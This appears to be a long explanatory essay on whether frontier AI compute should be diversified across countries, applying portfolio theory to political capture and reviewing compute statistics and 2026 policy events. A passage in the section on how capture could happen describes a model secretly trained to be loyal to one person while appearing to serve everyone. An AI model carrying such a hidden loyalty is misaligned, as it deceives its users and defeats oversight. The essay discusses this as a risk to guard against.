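# Should frontier AI compute be spread across political systems? The diversification argument and its critics

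## What frontier compute is and where it stands

Frontier compute is the stock of chips and data centres large enough to train or improve the most capable current AI models, or to run them at scale. Most of it is in the United States, so American elections, courts and presidents affect what the strongest AI systems do, including for people who have no vote there. Proponents of diversification compare this to an investment portfolio with everything in one asset, and recommend spreading the compute over several political systems. Critics reply that spreading it would put dangerous capabilities into more hands and push everyone to hurry. Both sides rely on facts about what the hardware does, how much of it there is, where it is and who runs it.

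### What the chips do

The hardware consists of graphics processing units (GPUs), mostly from Nvidia, and custom chips such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, defines an AI data centre as one or more neighbouring buildings that run these kinds of chips and share a hardware owner or operator.

Developers use the chips for training, inference and research. In training, thousands of chips work together for weeks or months, passing text and other data through a model and adjusting its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Inference means running the finished model to answer users' questions. A single answer takes very little computing, but OpenAI has around a billion users. Research consists of many smaller runs that help a developer decide how to carry out the main training run. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing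 the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for inference and the other half for research and training. In 2024, research and training took the larger share, and most of that went to experiments rather than final training runs.

A large training run needs many powerful chips with fast links between them, while inference can run on older chips in smaller, more scattered sites. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of public cloud services by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who sorted countries into a "Compute North" with chips fit for training, a "Compute South" with chips for inference, and a "Compute Desert" with no GPUs. They found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, and GPUs in 30 of those.

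No fixed number of chips makes compute "frontier", because the most capable models of the day keep needing more. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which compares any stock of chips with Nvidia's H100, a chip that can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second:

H100e = (number of chips × peak operations per second per chip) ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

The frontier of AI compute moves quickly. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Colossus 2, a site in Memphis with about 1.475 million H100e, could perform that many in just under an hour if every chip ran at peak speed. Real training runs fall well short of peak, but even at a third of it the site would need only about three hours.

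Frontier compute is narrower than AI compute. Epoch AI points out that much of the world's AI compute is not used by the top developers. Its median estimates for the five it follows (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI) add up to about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's AI research institute, puts the world total at 17.1 million. The two numbers may not refer to the same month, and the ranges around the first are wide, but the five developers seem to use over a third of the total. All five are American. People count national shares of all AI compute, so these figures probably understate the American share of frontier compute in the strict sense.

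### Why outsiders can count it

Large data centres are easier to locate than talent or data. A researcher who takes a job abroad carries her knowledge with her, and nobody can measure how much. A dataset can be copied in hours, leaving the original in place. But a large data centre needs land, a power connection, cooling and tens of thousands of chips that come from very few places. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. The Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) explains that nearly all advanced AI chips are also packaged, or turned from bare silicon into usable parts, in Taiwan, which lets Epoch track them through customs records.

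The buildings are also easy to spot. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists the features its researchers look for in satellite images: rows of cooling units outside or on the roof, a line of backup diesel generators, and a nearby electrical substation. A warehouse may have one of these but rarely all of them. In the United States, the generators normally need an air-quality permit, and the permit file often gives the address, the owner and the number of buildings.

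From the cooling equipment the researchers then work back to the computers inside:

IT power = (cooling capacity per unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that the computing hardware alone can draw. Dividing it by the power needed for each chip and its share of the server gives the number of chips. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, and their model put the cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, close to the figure of about 212 implied by a permit for the same building. For Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the method first gave 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Epoch thinks an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value four times out of five.

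### The largest sites

By the end of November 2026, Epoch AI's list held 99 AI data centres with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 20.4 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, ranked first with 1,246 megawatts, and the next four sites were also in the United States. The order changes quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), dated 6 November, still ranked Colossus 2 behind an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that serves the developer Anthropic.

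Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100e, about one-eighteenth of Colossus 2. It has 170 megawatts of IT power, so it uses about two and a half times as much electricity per unit of computing as Colossus 2.

This list is a poor guide to national shares of AI compute. Epoch estimates that it covers 46 per cent of the world's deployed AI compute, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79 per cent, so more than half may be at sites it omits. It leaves out most sites under 100 megawatts and most that opened before 2024. Epoch accepts smaller sites outside the United States to make the list more balanced, but American permits and company statements are easier to find than those from other countries. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported just over 60 sites in July, with three of the top 60 in China, and Epoch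 AI's *AI data centers* listed 86 in September. The list grew both because new buildings opened and because Epoch was widening its search.

The figures describe capacity, meaning how much power a site could draw or how much computing it could do at full load. Satellite images cannot establish how heavily the machines are used, or whether they are training a model or handling customers' requests.

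### National shares, by location and by owner

The most familiar national figures date from 2025 and cover clusters, which are large groups of AI chips that work as one system. About three-quarters of the performance of the world's known clusters was in the United States and roughly 15 per cent was in China. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), puts the European Union's share at less than 5 per cent. It adds that all the major AI data centres that companies have disclosed in Europe together appear to hold less computing power than New Carlisle alone. The Chinese share is the least reliable of these figures. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch's cluster data in its own analysis, treats the Chinese entries as lower bounds because they include only verifiable systems.

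Epoch has since tried another method, adding up customs records and domestic chip production. Its October 2026 result, reported in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, is that 72 per cent of all AI compute since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. According to 何, the American share of new compute rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, and China has 18 per cent of the chips by number. China's share of compute is lower than its share of chips because it relies on weaker chips.

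The division of compute by owner differs from the division by location, since a company based in one country may build in another. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. It estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips. GZERO Media reports an Oxford University count of sites by operator, which gives small and giant sites equal weight.

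| What was counted | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known clusters, by location, 2025 | about 75% | about 15% | Gomes |
| AI compute since 2022, by location | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| AI compute at the end of 2025, by owner | 71% (five companies alone) | just over 5% | Epoch AI, Epoch AI |
| AI computing hubs, by operator | 87 hubs | 39 hubs | GZERO Media |

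The omissions matter most for China. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into the country by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute there, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both smuggled and rented chips and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100e, which it describes as reliable only to within an order of magnitude. None of this threatens the American lead, but it means we can only give a range for how far a second country is from holding a serious share of frontier compute.

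The users of a data centre may also be different from its owner. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they depend on and rent it from cloud companies. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, the older sister site of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that the country where a system is located may not be where its users are, because many of the systems in its data are open to customers elsewhere through the cloud. A data centre in Malaysia may thus have a foreign owner and customers in a third country, and its chips may have needed a US export licence.

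All these shares also go out of date quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) calculates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, most existing compute is always at most a couple of years old, so a country that bought heavily for two years could change its share considerably.

### The argument and the objections

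"Political system" in this debate means the institutions that decide who rules and what checks them, such as elections (where they exist), courts, legislatures, ruling parties, and the chain of command over police and army. Moving a data centre from Virginia to Ohio leaves it under the same president and Supreme Court. Moving it to France brings in French courts and voters, but national borders are only a rough guide, because an American owner would still have to answer to American law. Opinions differ on which systems should take part. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want a coalition of democracies to hold the lead, while GZERO Media reports that President Macron of France has invited the Gulf states, India, Brazil and Canada to pool their computing power.

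The diversification argument starts from the premise that any country's politics can fail. A leader or faction might gain unchecked use of the state's frontier AI (political capture) and use it to make their own position permanent. If that country holds most of the world's frontier compute, its failure decides the outcome for everyone, and the result may be lock-in, an outcome that nobody can later reverse. If several political systems each hold a substantial share and one fails, the others still have the means to resist it or at least to go on governing themselves differently. The argument assumes that these failures do not all happen together, but not that the United States is more likely to fail than other countries.

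The proliferation objection concerns the number of holders, meaning states or developers that can decide alone how a large body of frontier compute is used. Each new holder might misuse a dangerous model, lose its weights to thieves or have an accident. One such failure anywhere in the world is enough to cause some harms, such as the release of an engineered pathogen, so critics say that spreading compute increases the danger of those harms.

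According to the racing objection, moving compute from the leader to its followers shortens the lead, and everyone then builds more capable systems sooner and with less care. A developer or state with a long lead has time to stop and test a model before going further. If its rivals are close behind, it may lose the lead by pausing, so it cuts safety work, and the rivals do the same for the same reason.

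## How portfolio reasoning applies to political risk

The comparison with an investor's portfolio goes back to the economist Harry Markowitz. Investors had long spread their money across assets, but the usual theory gave them no reason to. Markowitz (1952) pointed out in *Portfolio Selection* that anyone who cares only about expected return should put everything into the asset with the highest expected return, and gains nothing by mixing assets that tie for highest. He proposed that investors also treat variance as undesirable. Variance is the average squared distance between the return and its expected value, so it is large when the return could be far from what the investor expects.

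### The formula, with states as assets

The variance of a portfolio's total return R is

Var(R) = Σᵢ wᵢ²σᵢ² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ wᵢwⱼρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ

The first sum goes through the assets one at a time. The second goes through every pair of different assets, counting each pair in both orders.

| Symbol | In finance | For frontier compute |
|---|---|---|
| i, j | assets | states |
| wᵢ | share of the money in asset i | share of frontier compute in state i |
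| Rᵢ | return on asset i | quality of the political outcome in state i |
| σᵢ | standard deviation of that return (the square root of its variance) | how uncertain that outcome is |
| ρᵢⱼ | correlation between two returns | how far good and bad outcomes in two states coincide |

The simplest way to score a political outcome is to give a state 1 if its institutions keep control of its AI and 0 if a leader or faction captures it. R is the share of the world's frontier compute held by states that score 1. If a state scores 1 with probability p, its score has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 when p is 0.9.

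Because of the second sum, a long list of holdings can still be a poor hedge. Markowitz's example was a portfolio of sixty different railway shares. An investor with the same money spread across railways, utilities, mines and factories is safer, because railways tend to do badly at the same time. Sixty data centres under one president carry the same kind of risk, and so may data centres in ten countries if the politics of those countries move together. Markowitz thought that buying more securities could not eliminate all the variance, because their returns are too closely related.

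### How many independent bets a spread is worth

Suppose that n states have equal shares, so that every w is 1/n, and that they all have the same σ and the same correlation ρ with one another. The first sum then has n terms of σ²/n², which add up to σ²/n. The second has n(n − 1) terms of ρσ²/n², which add up to (1 − 1/n)ρσ². Together they give

Var(R) = σ²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ]

With a single holder the variance is just σ². Dividing σ² by the expression above gives the effective number of independent bets, meaning the number of equal, uncorrelated holdings that would have the same variance:

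effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Four states with a correlation of 0.5 count as 4/2.5, or 1.6, independent bets. Adding more states soon helps very little, because the effective number of bets can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 when the correlation ρ is 0.5. In *Markowitz Revisited*, Markowitz (1976) called the general principle the "law of the average covariance". If returns have a strong tendency to move together, the results will vary widely however many holdings there are.

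Unequal shares also lower the effective number. If the states are uncorrelated, the second sum is zero and the effective number is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. Shares of 75, 15 and 10 per cent roughly match the 2025 cluster figures if everyone outside the United States and China counts as one bloc. Their squares (0.5625, 0.0225 and 0.01) add up to 0.595, so the effective number is about 1.7 even with no correlation. At a correlation of 0.5 it would be about 1.25.

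Dividing the last 10 per cent among more countries barely changes the effective number. As long as one state has 75 per cent, that number stays below 1/0.5625, or about 1.8, however the rest is divided. It can rise above that only if the leading state's share falls. Shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent would give about 2.6.

### What lower variance is worth

If each state has a 0.9 probability of governing its compute well, the expected share of well-governed compute is 90 per cent, whether one state has all of it or ten states share it. Spreading the compute lowers the variance but leaves the expected loss at 10 per cent. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much value each additional unit of well-governed compute adds.

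Let v(s) be the value of a future in which a share s of frontier compute goes well, with v(0) = 0 and v(1) = 1. The curve v is linear if every extra percentage point adds the same value, concave if the first points add the most, and convex if the last ones do. Finance has had the same discussion. Markowitz noted that by 1976 many academics were insisting that an investor should look at expected utility, the average of a curve like v, instead of the mean and variance.

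A single holder produces all or nothing, so the expected value is 0.9 for every curve. With two independent holders that have half each, both go well with probability 0.81, exactly one does with probability 0.18, and both fail with probability 0.01. The expected value is therefore 0.81 + 0.18 × v(½), and the three shapes give different answers:

- Linear, v(s) = s: 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.9
- Concave, v(s) = √s: 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.707 ≈ 0.937
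- Convex, v(s) = s²: 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.25 = 0.855

The same calculation works for other arrangements, again with a 0.9 chance that each state goes well:

| Holders | Effective number of bets | Linear | Square root | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Two equal, correlation 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.878 |
| Shares of 75, 15 and 10 per cent, uncorrelated | 1.7 | 0.900 | 0.935 | 0.864 |
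| Two equal, uncorrelated | 2 | 0.900 | 0.937 | 0.855 |
| Three equal, uncorrelated | 3 | 0.900 | 0.943 | 0.840 |

With the square-root value function, a correlation of 0.5 halves the gain from adding a second holder. Two independent holders provide most of the possible gain, because even an unlimited number could not raise the value above √0.9, or about 0.949.

A second state can be worth including even if it is less reliable than the first. If the leading state goes well with probability 0.9, then under the square-root value function an equal split does at least as well as relying on that state alone, provided the second goes well with probability at least 0.79, which makes it about twice as likely to fail. The diversification argument therefore does not require the United States to be an unusually risky host.

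The row for 75, 15 and 10 per cent is a problem for proponents, though, because on these assumptions a distribution much like today's already gets most of the benefit. Moving to equal thirds would add only 0.008. That calculation depends on the small holders surviving when the big one fails, which is doubtful.

### Which curve fits the future

You can tell which curve you hold by asking whether you would prefer a guarantee that half of the world's frontier compute ends up in good hands or a coin toss between all of it and none. If you prefer the guarantee, your curve is concave. If you are indifferent, it is linear, and if you prefer the coin toss, it is convex.

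Most people would probably take the guarantee, because the difference between no free societies and one seems larger than the difference between one and two. *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) appeals to a similar intuition. It is part of "Better Futures", an essay series by the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. MacAskill argues that the United States should want to share power and benefits after building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), because a guaranteed 80 per cent of a very large pie is much better than an 80 per cent chance of the whole pie and a 20 per cent chance of nothing. Both options have the same expected share, so anyone who agrees with him has a concave curve.

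Moral theory supports the intuition less than one might expect. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, discuss views on which value is proportional to the resources that people put to good use. On such a view, a splendid society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Someone who holds this view is indifferent between the guarantee and the coin toss.

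On other views, value has a ceiling. If the ceiling applies to the universe as a whole, humanity's contribution probably covers such a small stretch of the curve that the stretch is almost straight. The curve bends noticeably only if there is a fairly low ceiling on what humanity itself can add. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the difference with a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people, which they value at 0.8 of the best feasible future on the views with a ceiling and 0.0001 on the view without one. They think views with a low ceiling have serious problems, so on their account concavity is far from certain.

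Trade can also make the curve concave. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) imagines a world where most people want a pleasant common-sense utopia and a minority wants as much wellbeing as possible across the universe. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. A group with a small share of power can then achieve much more than a small share of its goals, but it needs some power to bargain with. The essay therefore counts concentration of power among the main obstacles to this kind of trade, because a small ruling group is less likely to include anyone with the right values. A small group chosen at random would have the same proportion of such people on average but with more variation, so the harm again comes from the shape of the curve.

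Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* models this idea with three kinds of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas" want to use distant resources for the best possible ends, "rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible, and "easygoers" are content with what is nearby. If B is the number of bodhisattvas and R the number of rivals, the future achieves B/(B + R) of its potential. If rivals are 1 per cent of powerholders, raising the bodhisattvas from 1 to 10 per cent lifts the value from 0.5 to 0.91, but raising them to 20 per cent lifts it only to 0.95. The curve is strongly concave because bodhisattvas can trade with easygoers, who want different things. Without easygoers, everyone who is not a bodhisattva is a rival, and the value equals the bodhisattvas' share of powerholders.

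The powerholders in this model are people, and a state may contain one or many of them. By the post's own very rough estimates, most of the benefit of adding powerholders is reached somewhere between ten thousand and a million, and a sizeable working democracy has more than that. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) similarly notes that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens is a change of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to the whole world adds only about one more. A second democracy with a lot of compute therefore adds little moral diversity while the first is healthy. It would be most useful if the first fell under one person's control.

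A captured state may also use its compute to do harm, which is worse than wasting it. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider views that add up good and bad things separately. On some of these views, a tiny amount of bad is enough to spoil an otherwise excellent future. Whether this is a reason to limit the number of holders depends on whether each extra unit of harm is as bad as the last. If it is, spreading compute doesn't change the expected harm, and the gain of 0.037 under the square root remains however heavily one weighs the harm.

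The result reverses if a small share in bad hands is enough to cause most of the damage. Suppose that value is the square root of the share in good hands minus twice the square root of the share in bad hands. One holder then scores 0.70 and two equal holders score about 0.66. A harm that any single holder could inflict on everyone, such as releasing an engineered pathogen, is an extreme case. The concave curve therefore fits political capture, where the surviving states still have something of value, much better than catastrophes that affect everyone.

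### Five conditions

Putting the pieces together, spreading frontier compute over several states reduces political risk in a way that is worth having only if:

1. host politics matters, so that the government of the place where a data centre stands affects how people use it;
2. political failures in different states are not fully correlated;
3. a partial failure stays partial, so that a captured state does not go on to take over the rest;
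4. value is concave in the share of compute that goes well;
5. spreading compute does not itself raise the chance of failure.

The weights in the formula are wrong if host politics does not matter, for instance because a foreign owner still makes the decisions. Each state should be weighted by the share of decisions it can make about its compute, which may be much smaller than its share of the chips.

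The formula depends on the correlation between states' failures, ρ, which is hard to estimate. If ρ = 1, spreading compute across more states does not reduce the risk. Allies may share media, technology and political movements, and rivals may react to the same shocks, so failures may not be independent in either group.

Whether a failure stays partial depends partly on how fast AI develops. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that if AI starts to speed up its own development, even a small lead could soon give one country or coalition a decisive advantage. It also describes the opposite possibility, in which new technology makes territory much easier to defend than to conquer, and a weaker state can hold out indefinitely. With two equal holders and the square-root curve, spreading compute does worse than concentrating it if a captured state would overwhelm the other more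 than about 29 per cent of the time.

Suppose that a captured state with 75 per cent of the compute always overwhelms the others, while a state with a third never can. The value of today's split of 75, 15 and 10 per cent then drops from 0.935 to about 0.89, slightly worse than having a single holder, because the small states can still fail but no longer protect against the failure of the large one. Equal thirds still score 0.943. Most of the case for evening out the shares therefore depends on whether the surviving states would be large enough to resist.

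The condition that spreading compute must not raise the chance of failure resembles Markowitz's assumption that an asset's return does not depend on how much of it the investor buys. That assumption is reasonable for someone with a few railway shares but much less so for compute, because a state that suddenly acquires a large amount may alarm its rivals or attract thieves. In the example with two equal holders, the benefit under the square-root function disappears if spreading raises each state's chance of failure from 10 per cent to a little over 15.

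Forethought's essay on improving the future recommends that democratic allies of the United States build more data centres so that power does not end up in one country, but warns that such measures could feed an international arms race. Dividing power also lets its holders threaten one another. Forethought's essay on compromise argues that a group could extort concessions by threatening to do things another group considers terrible, and that carrying out even a few such threats could destroy much of the value that trade creates. This risk arises only when power is divided, because a sole holder has nobody of comparable power to threaten.

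### Where the analogy breaks

An investor gets another year after a bad one, and can use decades of past returns to help estimate how assets move together. Markowitz suggested starting with estimates from such records and adjusting them by judgement. No state with very advanced AI has yet fallen to a faction, so any figure for ρ comes from older coups, elections and revolutions, which may be a poor guide.

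There may also be only one draw from the range of political outcomes. In Forethought's account of lock-in, a government that secures its power for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure forty more. If so, the variance is harder to estimate and also more important, because a good outcome later cannot make up for a bad one now. Risk can then be averaged only by spreading compute across states, rather than over time.

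Political risk has no market price. A fund manager can see in pounds or dollars how much expected return she gives up for a safer portfolio. There is no such figure for a one-point drop in the chance of political capture, and people with different values would not agree on one. The drawbacks of spreading compute, such as slower construction, duplicated power supplies and a shorter lead over rivals, are just as hard to compare.

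Finally, compute is harder to reallocate than stock. A shareholder who loses faith in a railway can sell within a day, but the owners of a data centre cannot move it out of a country whose politics are deteriorating, and that country's government can stop them from shipping out the chips. New construction can still change each country's share of compute, but someone has to decide on it before the trouble starts, and no single investor controls that decision. The shares result from the separate choices of companies and governments, and the state with the largest share has the most power to keep it.

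## The case for spreading: one country's politics as a single point of failure

The portfolio formula does not explain why a political failure in one country should decide anything for people in others. The diversification argument fills that gap with five premises:

1. Frontier AI gives whoever controls it decisive advantages over everyone who lacks it.
2. The host state can take control of the frontier AI on its territory, or direct how others use it.
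3. Any state's politics can fail in a way that leaves its frontier AI to one leader or faction.
4. Such a failure may become lock-in.
5. Other holders of frontier compute could check a captured state.

If all five are true, spreading frontier compute over several political systems lowers the risk that one country's failure settles the outcome for everyone.

Premises 1 and 5 are in tension. If frontier AI makes its controller unbeatable, a rival with a fifth of the compute cannot resist. If the advantage is slight, a captured state poses little danger to its neighbours, so they have little reason to guard against it. The argument works only if the advantage is decisive against people who have no frontier AI but not against people who have a good deal of it.

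### How decisive the advantage is

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) warns that states with the best models may make breakthroughs in economic productivity, science and war, including cyberattacks that make conventional defences obsolete. Their lead would grow further if the models sped up the development of their successors. Forethought's note on world government describes a more extreme case, in which the first project to reach superintelligence might automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, raise an army very quickly and disarm every other military power without bloodshed. Its author calls this speculative but plausible.

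Present leads are much smaller. Abecassis and colleagues report that openly released models, whose weights anyone can download, generally lag the best closed ones by more than six months, though some nearly match them in certain capabilities after about three. A six-month lead in language models matters to a software company, but no state has used one to conquer another. In its note, Forethought also allows for a future in which bottlenecks slow progress and competitors soon catch up. Premise 1 is therefore a forecast about later systems, and it depends heavily on how much of the work of improving AI will be automated.

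### What the host government can do

A government can direct a data centre it does not own, as the US government did in June 2026 with only a letter. Forethought points out that a company's own government starts with far more hard power than the company, can monitor it, and can take it over if it becomes too powerful.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive, received on 12 June, barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, the company's most capable public model, and Mythos 5, the more restricted model on which Fable 5 is based. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, including Americans.

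The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. In a later statement carried by the regulatory news service MLex (2026), Anthropic traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers. Anthropic, which had an interest in the matter, maintained that the technique had turned up only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. OpenAI faced a similar request that month. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners at first.

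Allied governments lost access too. According to *Inteligencia artificial* (2026), an opinion piece in the Spanish outlet infoLibre, 15 of them, including Spain's, gained access to Mythos on 2 June and lost it in under two weeks. When the controls ended, Anthropic could give Mythos 5 back to American organisations, but it still had to work out with the US government how to widen access for foreign partners.

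The practical harm was small. Fable 5 had been public for barely a week, and the Atlantic Council's *When the plug gets pulled* notes that few institutions relied on either model yet. The order may not have been aimed at foreigners. Ballesteros, in *Keeping Europe's Technological Choices Open*, cites reporting that a ban on foreign nationals was the fastest legal way to force a general pause. The infoLibre piece replies that the motive makes no difference to those who lose access. That is true of exposure, since one department of one government had changed in a single evening what people around the world could use. The motive does matter for capture, because a government that restricts access as a clumsy safety measure is not seizing power.

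The order also complicates premise 2, because it applied to a company and to the nationality of its users, wherever the servers were. If Anthropic had been running Fable 5 on chips in Paris, French users would still have lost access. Only a developer outside American jurisdiction with its own compute could have offered them a substitute that the US government could not switch off.

Two decisions later in the year had slower effects. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Following a meeting on 3 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by the end of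 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). If they comply, this will affect how they monitor models used in many countries, although the only parties to the accord are one government and six American companies.

In early October Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as his AI czar and head of a new "Super Intelligence Force". According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the group has 120 days to report on AI risks, civil liberties and standards for advanced models, and may consider whether developers should have a legal duty to report security breaches. Its findings go to the president and his chief of staff. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative lacked a durable strategy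 backed by Congress. The president's own appointees are therefore drafting recommendations that could shape AI for people who cannot vote for or against him. It is not unusual for a president to set up a task force, so the new post is no sign of capture.

### Dependency or weakness

Other countries can lose from this arrangement even if American politics stays healthy. Abecassis and colleagues describe a choice between dependency and weakness for states that cannot build frontier models themselves. A state that adopts American or Chinese systems becomes dependent on the supplier's home state, which can copy sensitive data, hold back the best capabilities, cut off service or impose worse terms of trade. The models also come with the supplier's values built in. A state that limits its use of foreign systems to avoid these risks becomes weak, because others pull ahead of it in productivity,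 science and military power.

They worry most about public services, because citizens cannot opt out of a tax office or school system that runs on a foreign model, whereas a private firm can change suppliers. They also mention that if AI replaces labour in whole industries, a country without frontier access may be unable to take part in those industries at any price, which would be worse than either dependency or weakness.

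The best reply comes from Ballesteros, who points out that the United States also depends on other countries, for Taiwanese chips, Dutch lithography (the machines that print circuits onto silicon) and talent from all over the world. She thinks Europe should seek enough leverage to make the dependence reciprocal, and that full independence is neither possible nor desirable. The multinational project that Abecassis and colleagues propose would not be fully independent either, since it would at first run on American-designed chips.

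Allies' behavior in 2026 suggests that they saw the dilemma and could not escape it. In late June, while Fable 5 was still switched off, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that the European Commission also hoped for more intensive talks with Anthropic about access to Mythos. An Emirati minister wanted trusted partners to help set the controls. In an action plan of 7 July, which Sevenard and Cook discuss in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (2026), the Commission conceded that companies outside the EU develop most frontier capabilities. In October Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, still counted the shutoff among the reasons Europe wanted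 AI sovereignty.

Countries that depend on another country's compute have a reason to want their own even if they see no risk of a coup there, but this reason is weaker for anyone else. An American who trusts American institutions could answer that allies need guaranteed access to models, not a share of the chips. To convince her, proponents of spreading compute have to argue that her own government might fail.

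### How capture could happen

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask whether the West should have one project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do) or several. They think a single project would make a coup in the United States easier in three ways.

A small group could keep the best systems to itself. Competing companies have to sell their strongest models to keep up with one another, which gives many people access to something close to the best. A single project faces no such pressure, and nobody outside it has similar capabilities.

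Someone inside the project could also give a model a secret loyalty, training it to serve one person while it appears to serve everybody. Detecting this takes technical expertise and a motive to look, and rival developers have both. With only one project, there are fewer independent experts who could notice it.

Finally, the project and the government would become more closely tied. Hadshar and Davidson expect any AGI project to work closely with the US government, but several companies would have to share the president's attention. A single project would get more of that attention and more of the government's other resources, and it and the government would be less able to check each other.

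A government could try to prevent this by writing rules into the project's charter. The rules might let many companies adapt and resell the models, or forbid the project from lobbying or buying media companies. Hadshar and Davidson think such rules would be less robust than having several projects, because competitors must watch each other to survive, whereas a government can drop a policy. They had seen no plan that would clearly stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own checks.

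Their verdict is tentative. They find it very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad overall, and their best guess is that it would be bad because of the concentration of power. They published the work as a rough research note and list several ways in which they could be wrong:

- Perhaps only a single project could be made secure enough against theft.
- Regulation might fail to restrain competition between Western companies.
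- Someone might design a single project with checks that hold.
- The danger from misaligned AI or from the spread of world-ending technology might outweigh the danger of concentrated power. They put the chance of doom from misalignment below 10 per cent, which they acknowledge is lower than many people's estimate.

They also expect the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement to matter more than the choice between them.

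This reasoning concerns projects within the West. Applying it to states is a further step, though part of it becomes stronger. One president can give the same instruction to several companies, as nearly happened with Anthropic and OpenAI in June, but not to companies under several governments. Foreign developers and intelligence services would also have the skill and motive to look for secret loyalties in American models.

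But another part of the argument is weaker when applied to countries. Forethought's case against centralising relies on the US government to keep several companies from racing recklessly and to make them protect their weights. No authority can do that for the United States and China, or even for the United States and France. So it is consistent to accept Hadshar and Davidson's conclusion about companies and reject diversification across countries.

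Critics of premise 3 can also argue that the United States already has strong internal checks, and the events of 2026 partly support them. In March the Defence Secretary labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused contract terms that would have let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, including autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Anthropic sued. According to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), a federal judge paused the designation, although an appeals court had refused to do so in a parallel case. A government is not captured if a company can refuse the Pentagon's terms, sue and stay in business. In November, Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicted that the newly elected Democratic majorities would investigate what technology companies had done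 over the past two years.

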